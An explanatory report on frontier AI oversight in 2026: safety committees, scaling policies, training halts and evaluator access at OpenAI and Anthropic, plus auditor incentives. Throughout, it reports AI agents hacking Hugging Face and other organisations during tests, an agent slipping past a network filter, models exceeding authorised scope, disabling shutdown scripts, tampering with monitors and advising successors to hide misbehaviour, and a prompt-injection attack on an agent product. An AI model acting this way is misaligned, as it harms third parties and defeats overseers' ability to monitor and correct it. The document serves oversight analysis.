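- The corporation has to give the non-profit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.

Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally requested two release delays. He said its requests for more data had also held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that a separate body has slowed a frontier developer's releases. But Not For Private Gain points out that nobody outside the company knows when or why the committee acted. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

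### The challenge over Hugging Face

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked what the committee had done about the events that led to the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. OpenAI didn't realise that its own models were behind the attack until about a week after it happened.

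OpenAI has said that the committee oversees its investigation of the incident, but not whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings. The campaign doubts that the committee could have supervised the tests, since its members are part-time directors and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff. Except for Kolter, every non-profit director also sits on the corporation's board. OpenAI added two directors in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but they joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

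These criticisms rest partly on a lack of public information, and OpenAI could have assigned staff to the committee without announcing it. The campaign is fairly careful about this, rating OpenAI "compliant" on the power to halt releases, based on Kolter's testimony, and only "potentially noncompliant" on resources and on putting the mission first.

A bigger problem is that the committee's clearest power covers releases, while the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. The right of approval might extend to tests, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". Even a broad right would help little if nobody has to tell the committee about suspicious log entries. In late June, low-ranking employees who didn't yet understand what they were seeing in effect made the decision to carry on.

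OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of capability in hacking, biology or AI research. OpenAI was supposed to add safeguards for such models to the framework before one appeared, but it rated its Astra model critical for hacking before doing so. In May 2026 it had also published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking this narrower framework, but according to Not For Private Gain, the framework leaves out the commitment to stop development.

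### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that this is the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks and that Bonta counts 80 known incidents.

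The two reported legal grounds are public nuisance and California's law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither depends on the 2025 commitments. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to how OpenAI develops and tests models, and to make it surrender profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

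The suit names both the business and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit whose board committee is supposed to provide the oversight, according to *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The article is from The Vanguard USA, a small outlet that draws partly on the trade publication CyberScoop. It also reports that the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested these claims. But if a state with subpoena powers has struggled to get the records, a part-time committee with no known staff may well struggle too.

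A judge could issue an order that OpenAI's executives must obey. But the state sued four months after the attack, and legal action that slow can't stop a test while it is going wrong. The power is mainly useful as a deterrent and as a way to impose lasting rules.

### Anthropic's officer and trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, requires stronger safeguards for stronger models. The policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer to make sure the company follows it. In the versions before 2026, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, and the board approved changes to the policy after consulting the company's trust. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, became the Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. The officer therefore has real authority, but Kaplan is also one of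 the senior people responsible for the research, so in Schuett's terms he is in two lines at once.

Such an officer can enforce only what the policy contains, and Anthropic has loosened it more than once. In the original version, Anthropic promised to define the safeguards for each level of risk before its models reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 without keeping that promise. Anthropic answered that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the promise.

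Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, went further and dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One defence of this change is that a lone pause mostly hands the lead to less careful rivals. But Amodei himself says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition for a pause may seldom hold.

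The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can influence such decisions through the company's board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, the trust generally elects and can remove a majority of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the filing gives the trust no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. To stop a launch against his will, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected. The directors would then have to outvote or dismiss him, and the launch could be over before they did.

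The trust's majority on the board is also less solid than it sounds. Shortly before the stock-market listing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described a board of seven with one of the trust's four seats vacant. That left three directors on each side, with the chief executive breaking ties. After the listing, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a repost of a news story, the trust fills three of the seven seats by itself and nominates a fourth director, who needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control.

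In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he calls a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board does have a safety and risk committee, a kind of body that the White House accord of September 2026 calls for. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

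### The halts of 2026

Both companies stopped or delayed work in the second half of 2026. Some halts affected reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks in simulated environments. Pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, was also delayed once.

| Halt | Known decision-maker | Evidence behind it | Earlier outside pressure |
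| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August: two-week pause in reinforcement learning for deployment; largest planned run on hold until 28 August | OpenAI, nobody named | The Hugging Face attack and signs that Astra was near a critical level in hacking | Yes, Hugging Face had gone public and told law enforcement |
| OpenAI, September: pause in other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | OpenAI, nobody named | An agent's escape from network limits, or agents probing government sites (reports differ) | Yes, including a state investigation |
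| OpenAI, late September: GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | OpenAI, after its researchers raised concerns | Internal tests in which the model overstepped its authorised scope | General pressure, none known about this model |
| Anthropic, August: higher-risk training environments paused for several weeks | Anthropic, nobody named | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | OpenAI's disclosure came first |
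| Anthropic, autumn: next pretraining run delayed by at least six weeks | Announced by Amodei | No specific incident; a wish for better security and alignment | General pressure, no known demand for this delay |

Reports disagree about the cause of OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India attributed it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. If the Press Trust of India is right, OpenAI reacted within days to a problem it had caught itself, which would be a clear improvement on July. OpenAI acted much more slowly if the Associated Press is right, since the pause then came long after the behaviour that prompted it.

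GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a staff warning that led to a halt. OpenAI gave up a planned October launch, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers had voiced. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The case doesn't show whether the researchers could have stopped the launch if the executives had disagreed.

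Anthropic described its August pause in a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had also halted outside cybersecurity evaluations. A month earlier, it had reported the three break-ins, which it found by reviewing its own records of 141,000 evaluation runs. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack nine days before that report, and the disclosure gave every developer a strong reason to check its own records.

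### Anthropic's delayed training run

Press reports at the start of December said that Anthropic had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. The company did announce this, but the reports all rely on Amodei's essay of 30 November. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that, according to Amodei, no particular incident prompted the delay and he will extend it if safety work falls short. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research is continuing and that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. The company also postponed some launches and the full internal use of one advanced model, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

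The blog Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check any of this, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. However, its post *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the October share filing already mentioned a recent decision to delay pretraining by "more than a month". A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic moved something.

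If that account of the filing is right, Anthropic had made the decision by 26 October, before its shares began trading and before METR's November report on how much faster the company was developing its models. Neither event can have caused the delay, although METR's researchers were already working inside the company by then. The industry was under heavy pressure throughout this period, and Bonta had said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

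It is hard to tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because rivals are so close behind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

The delay is also hard to reconcile with the company's written policy. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February, then unilaterally held back a training run in the autumn. Mowshowitz had read the October filing as saying that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic's leaders evidently still want the freedom to stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that if the company ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Under the current arrangements, the company's leaders would make that judgment themselves.

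### Stopping when management disagrees

OpenAI held back its largest planned training run and shelved a new model while its rivals kept releasing theirs. These halts count against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a developer to stop.

The five cases are much weaker evidence that a separate body can force a stop. In each, the company announced the halt as its own decision, and nothing public suggests that its executives had opposed it. A safety committee adds most when it wants to stop and executives want to go ahead, and no such case is on record at either company.

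A committee could still have influenced these decisions in private. The public learned of the OpenAI committee's two formal requests only because Kolter had to testify in a lawsuit about something else. So the lack of any mention of committees in the announcements is only weak evidence that they played no part.

Outside pressure is more likely to have mattered, since the halts all came after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. But the developers also learned something about their own models from the attack, and a careful company might have paused for that reason alone.

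OpenAI could settle part of the question with little effort. Its agreements with the attorneys general require an annual public report on its mission, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to list in that report when and how the committee required safeguards or delayed a model. The most useful addition would be what management wanted to do before the committee intervened.

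## What outside evaluators may see, ask and publish

An outside evaluator can investigate and report, but it can't halt a training run or a release. Its influence therefore depends on what the developer lets it see, whom it may question and how much it may publish. Developers and evaluators negotiate these terms in each contract, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees them. In the autumn of 2026, however, OpenAI and several evaluators published some of their terms.

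METR has said that its early pilot evaluations for developers were not audits. In such a pilot, the evaluator mostly tests the model it receives and reports how the model behaved, whereas an audit also checks the developer's claims.

### Five degrees of access

An evaluator with access only to the public product can test whether a model will interfere when somebody tries to switch it off. The evaluator opens an account like any customer, gives the model a long task, tells it halfway through that it is about to be shut down, and watches what happens. Anyone can repeat this test, and the developer has no say over who runs it. But the model is already on sale by then, and the test doesn't show how the developer ran its own tests or whether it softened or left out bad results. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products.

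Early access to a model lets an evaluator find problems while the developer can still fix them, and gives the evaluator time to learn how the system works. In July 2025, OpenAI worked this way with CAISI, the US government's testing centre, on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for a user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI studied the system early and then attacked the released version. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. It then combined them with a trick that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites.

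The third degree covers the model's internals and its reasoning traces. The internals are the numbers a neural network computes on the way to an answer, and interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes for itself while working on a problem. In the shutdown test, the trace might show that the model cooperated only because it suspected it was being tested. Earlier joint work by Apollo and OpenAI found that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behaviour, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

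Even a model that passes the test honestly may have passed because the developer trained it on something very similar. John Steidley, chief of staff at the research group Palisade, has argued that only training data and evaluation logs can settle whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of shutdown resistance, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Training records also include checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in its training, which an evaluator can use to find out when a behaviour first appeared. For instance, Apollo and OpenAI have reported that as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour the preferences of whoever grades them over users' instructions, a trend that an evaluator could not see by testing only the finished model.

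Staff interviews and internal messages give evaluators the deepest access. An engineer may know that the model disabled a shutdown script during an internal project and that the project's manager decided not to report it, which no test of the model would reveal. Messages also show what people wrote before they knew an evaluator would read it. Messages are the hardest material for a company to share, because the same channel may include discussion of a lawsuit, a colleague's health and an unreleased product.

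Access to more material helps evaluators only if they have time to read it. METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

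### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can give, because a list of the files the auditor opened doesn't directly show readers how far to trust the audit's conclusion.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can establish | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI in general |
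| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company as well as in single systems | Recommended near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Few untested assumptions, and evidence from the full range of relevant systems and processes | Stronger conclusions about the whole company, though short of ruling out deception | Not yet feasible |
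| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to do without trust in the company | That the company has not deceived the auditor on anything significant | Not yet feasible |

At AAL-1, an auditor might test a copy of a model and confirm that it refuses to help with biological weapons, but would largely assume that the developer sells the same model and has described its safeguards correctly. An AAL-2 auditor checks more of this for itself and also examines the organisation. Brundage and colleagues want this wider view because they worry about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, a company could pass every test of its public chatbot while its own engineers use a version with the safeguards off.

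Brundage and colleagues say the two highest levels are out of reach for both technical and organisational reasons. Part of the technical difficulty is that, to rule out deception, an auditor would need proof that it had tested the model the company really uses, that the logs were complete and that no training run was missing from the records. Nearly all of this evidence is on the company's own computers, where a dishonest company could alter it.

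The Hugging Face investigation is a small example of the problem. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood planned two days at OpenAI but went back twice more. They noticed gaps in the transcripts and told OpenAI, which supplied a fuller set only during their final visit. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI withheld the transcripts on purpose. But the researchers could ask for the missing ones only because they noticed the gaps, and a company that wanted to deceive them would have tried not to leave any. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research into methods that would make the higher levels possible.

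An audit at any level also goes out of date. Developers change their models and the surrounding software so often that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors attach conditions to each finding and that the finding lapse when a condition no longer holds. METR and Redwood faced this problem in the summer of 2026 when they tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They assessed the version in place on 21 July, but OpenAI was expanding the system while they worked.

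### Two pledges in September

Brundage and colleagues published their proposal in January 2026. In September, the heads of two developers promised evaluators access that would go well beyond AAL-1. On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators with employee-level access and said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". The same day, Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said a few days later that they should have "editorial independence".

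Neither phrase is precise, because employees of a large company don't see everything. A researcher at OpenAI, for example, may have no access to the contracts or the security logs. METR offered a workable definition in October, when it proposed that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". That makes the promise testable, because one can check whether the evaluator can open whatever a safety researcher on the developer's staff would open to answer the same question.

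On 21 September GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The paper sets out seven design questions, from the scope of an assessment to what an evaluator should do when it finds something urgent. It recommends that developers begin embedded assessments at once, covering at least how they monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. The assessments should run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. GovAI also argues that embedding evaluators can be more secure than other kinds of deep access, presumably because the evaluators work on site and no confidential material has to leave the building.

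Evaluators issued their own minimum conditions that month in a public letter, asking for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The one-page White House accord at the end of September also called for independent evaluation but gave no instructions for carrying it out.

### The October negotiations

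Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. This was more control than their leaders' statements had implied. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices could carry trade secrets to rivals. The precautions under discussion included having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

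Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. For new evaluators, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October, so the company may have softened its position that week.

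A developer has much more power over a report if it can approve it than if it can only comment on it. A developer that can only comment has to persuade the evaluator that a passage is wrong. That is reasonable, and Brundage and colleagues also want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors. But a developer with approval rights can hold a critical report until after a launch, which has much the same effect as editing out the criticism.

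It is unclear which treatment Anthropic's first embedded evaluator will get. The company chose Faculty, a British AI firm owned by Accenture, and said in September that it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. If Faculty counts as new to Anthropic, it could be working under an approval right that Amodei's pledge seemed to exclude. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

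OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The terms of METR and Redwood's monitoring exercise that summer were different. OpenAI received their full 61-page report, but the two groups had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The groups said that some of their earlier evaluations had allowed such disclosure and that they expected more transparency in future. The parties had settled those terms before the September pledges, which may explain the difference.

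Evaluators can also hold back when no clause requires it. METR and Redwood said they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI's feedback. They stood by the findings and said that, apart from this editing and the redactions, OpenAI's requests had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgment calls. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Formal editorial independence doesn't remove that pressure while the developer decides which evaluators to invite back.

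### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, which it calls "assessors", in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A year earlier, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessment as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. The new agreements extend to models that are still in training or used only by OpenAI's own staff, the stage at which the Hugging Face attack began.

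| Evaluator | Extent | What OpenAI agreed to open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, reasoning traces, monitoring records, approved staff |
| METR | One training run, OpenAI's largest in reinforcement learning so far; a second assessment agreed in outline | Checkpoints from that run, records of what the model did in training and tests, monitoring records |
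| Transluce | Six weeks on site | OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, models, safety documents, approved researchers |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | Training runs that it helps to monitor and debug | Model internals, which it analyses on its own software |

These arrangements differ in how free the evaluator is. METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run and can follow up on what it finds. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of tests OpenAI has already designed, with conclusions for both the company and the public. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

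OpenAI also published general protocols covering scope, on-site security, conversations with employees, disputes and publication. The Apollo agreement is a useful example of how such clauses work, because Apollo has described its terms in some detail.

Apollo is examining whether models try to subvert the methods that OpenAI uses to align and control them or their successors. One reason to look is that OpenAI's own research found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began to leave notes advising future versions of itself to hide mistakes and misbehaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo's task is to test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Its access is limited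 to the agreed claims and to particular models and periods.

**Withholding.** OpenAI can refuse to share material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to refuse merely because the material is unfavourable, but Apollo can't easily check the real reason for a refusal because it hasn't seen the material. A dispute procedure could help, especially if someone outside the team whose model is under review made the final decision. GovAI says a clear escalation route helps make outside scrutiny meaningful.

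**Interviews.** OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak with. Apollo can suggest names, and OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer therefore can't raise a concern with Apollo in confidence. Few would find it easy to raise one openly at a company that had dismissed three safety researchers the month before. One of them said he was dismissed because of his contacts with METR.

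**Attestation.** Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement confirming it. A fair reason for this rule is that a casual remark may be wrong, whereas a company is answerable for a fact it confirms in writing. But the rule also lets OpenAI decide which embarrassing remarks become usable evidence. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

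Apollo will write two public reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detection. Each will include the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

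Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its own work, which it calls "meta-transparency" and regards as an essential part of the pilot. METR and Redwood had less freedom in the summer, when they couldn't independently disclose redactions. This right gives OpenAI somewhat more reason to avoid restrictions, since every refusal may appear in a public report, but it gives Apollo no extra access.

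### A true finding without its evidence

An invented case shows what redaction can do under terms like these. Suppose Apollo compares two checkpoints of an OpenAI model. In 1,000 trial tasks, the earlier one tampers with its monitoring software 3 times and the later one 90 times. Between the two checkpoints, OpenAI changed the program that grades the model's answers during training. Apollo repeats a small part of the training with the old grader, and the tampering stays rare. This is strong evidence that the new grader caused the increase.

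OpenAI then asks Apollo to remove the description of the grader, which a rival could copy, and the figures and transcripts, which would help a rival learn how the grader works. The published report contains only one sentence saying that a change in training made the model more likely to tamper with its monitors, and a note that OpenAI has redacted the evidence.

The sentence is still true, and Apollo has kept control of its conclusion. But a reader can't tell whether tampering rose from 0.3% to 9% or from 0.3% to 0.4%. Other researchers can't judge whether the trial tasks were realistic, and other developers can't judge whether their own graders carry the same risk. If OpenAI said publicly that the effect was small and had been dealt with, Apollo couldn't publish the numbers that would show whether this was true.

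Suppose also that an engineer told Apollo that the team had noticed the tampering and kept the grader because it improved the model's coding scores. That would probably be the most important fact in the report. If OpenAI declined to attest to it, Apollo could disclose the refusal, but readers would learn little from it, because a company would also decline to confirm a false story.

Nobody in this example has to act in bad faith. One of Reuters' sources said that the information a developer regards as crucial intellectual property can be the same information outsiders need to judge a model's risk. A partial remedy is to give different readers different versions. Apollo could publish the two percentages and leave out the grader's design. A government institute could read the full text, as Brundage and colleagues want some regulators to do with audits, and at least confirm that the evidence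 supports the sentence.

### The criticism and OpenAI's replies

Critics mostly compared the November terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked.

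Mother Jones added that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an evaluator's team. It also pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI, so it isn't neutral, but the magazine's main points match what the evaluators say about their own terms.

Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable. One critic, Tomek Korbak, was among the three researchers the company dismissed in October. He had been the technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a weak source, he thinks the programme treats auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks. He has a personal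 dispute with the company, but he also knows better than most people what evaluators there ask for and what they get.

Transluce said that its pilot did not offer access comparable to what Altman described. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights, but has also said that the terms fall short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Both groups hope to be invited back, so their willingness to say this is fairly good evidence that the pilots gave less access than Altman described.

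Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the terms by saying the company was opening some of its most sensitive tools and models, and the ones that matter most for checking its safety claims. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, lists source code, training data and monitoring systems among the resources that evaluators can receive, depending on what each evaluation needs. That is far more than outsiders had a year earlier. The criticism can still hold, because an evaluator who sees very sensitive material for one question may see nothing for another.

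The worry about trade secrets is legitimate, but it also applies to employees, since researchers often move between these companies and can take secrets to a rival. OpenAI manages that risk with contracts and security controls, and it could apply the same ones to evaluators. In the summer exercise, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. OpenAI's staff accompanied them, and both worked on company devices that never left the premises. Unlike employees, however, the same evaluation organisation may work for several competing developers at once. Barring evaluators from doing so would protect secrets, but there are so few qualified evaluators that some developers would be left without one.

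A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. Official standards don't exist yet, but GovAI, METR and the signatories of the September letter had all published proposals before OpenAI announced its terms, and a company can let an evaluator read its Slack without an industry standard. The argument for starting small is more convincing, because neither side has much experience with these evaluations and a company may give more access after a good first pilot. Mowshowitz takes roughly this view. He is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but says it has not kept Altman's promise. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge, which he reads as a possible retreat.

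Early signs from the largest pilot are not encouraging. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating it as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes is a minor outlet, and the dispute may be partly about timing. OpenAI's November announcement divided Apollo's work into two stages and listed the material it would provide for the first, so OpenAI may consider the rest still to be negotiated.

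With evidence from one part of one model's training, Apollo could support or undermine the claim that this part didn't reward subversion. It could conclude very little about whether models have attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them, or whether the company's monitors would have caught it. Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. Apollo has the right to describe its limits, so if it finds nothing wrong in the part it has seen, it can tell readers how small that part was.

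## Who pays the evaluators and who chooses them

An evaluator with full control over its report may still have a financial reason to soften it. In most audit markets, the company under audit chooses its auditor and pays the fee (the auditee-pays model). Both know that a company that dislikes one auditor's report can hire a different auditor the next year. Frontier AI has no standard arrangement yet. Some evaluators accept developers' money and others refuse it, but in either case the developer usually decides which evaluators get access.

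### What an honest report costs the auditor

In a hypothetical case, an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer, on a contract with four years left. It finds a serious flaw in the developer's safeguards and can either report it plainly or play it down.

If the auditor reports the flaw plainly, there is a 50% chance that the developer ends the contract, which has $8 million in fees remaining. Reporting the flaw therefore costs the auditor $4 million on average. If the auditor plays the flaw down, there is a 10% chance that the truth comes out and it loses $20 million in business from other clients. Playing the flaw down therefore costs $2 million on average, half as much as reporting it.

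Now suppose an outside body assigns auditors to developers at random and pays them a fixed fee from a common fund. The developer can no longer drop the auditor, so the auditor loses no income by reporting honestly, and the risk of being exposed for a dishonest report is the same as before.

| | Developer chooses and pays | Outside body assigns and pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average cost of an honest report | 50% of $8 million = $4 million | $0 |
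| Average cost of a softened report | 10% of $20 million = $2 million | 10% of $20 million = $2 million |
| Cheaper choice for the auditor | Softening, by $2 million | Honesty, by $2 million |

The example is crude because it treats the whole fee as profit, but it shows what else could change the auditor's choice. Even if the developer still picks the auditor, honesty becomes cheaper once the chance of exposure rises above 20%, so somebody could recheck the auditor's work instead of reassigning it. Random assignment can also fail. If the auditor's parent company expects $10 million in profit from other work with the developer, and an honest report puts half of that at risk, honesty again costs $5 million.

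The fee in this example is the same whatever the report says. Promising that payment won't depend on the findings doesn't solve the problem, because the auditor is worried about losing later fees.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest field evidence on this problem comes from an experiment on factory pollution audits in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants in the experiment hired private firms to do these audits. The rules for auditors looked strict. The state's pollution board recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. It could also strike off auditors who filed false reports.

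A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 on average for an audit. Auditors and plants said that a plant could get a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). At those prices, some auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the pollution board. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 of these under new rules for the audits of 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

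- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

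Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions.

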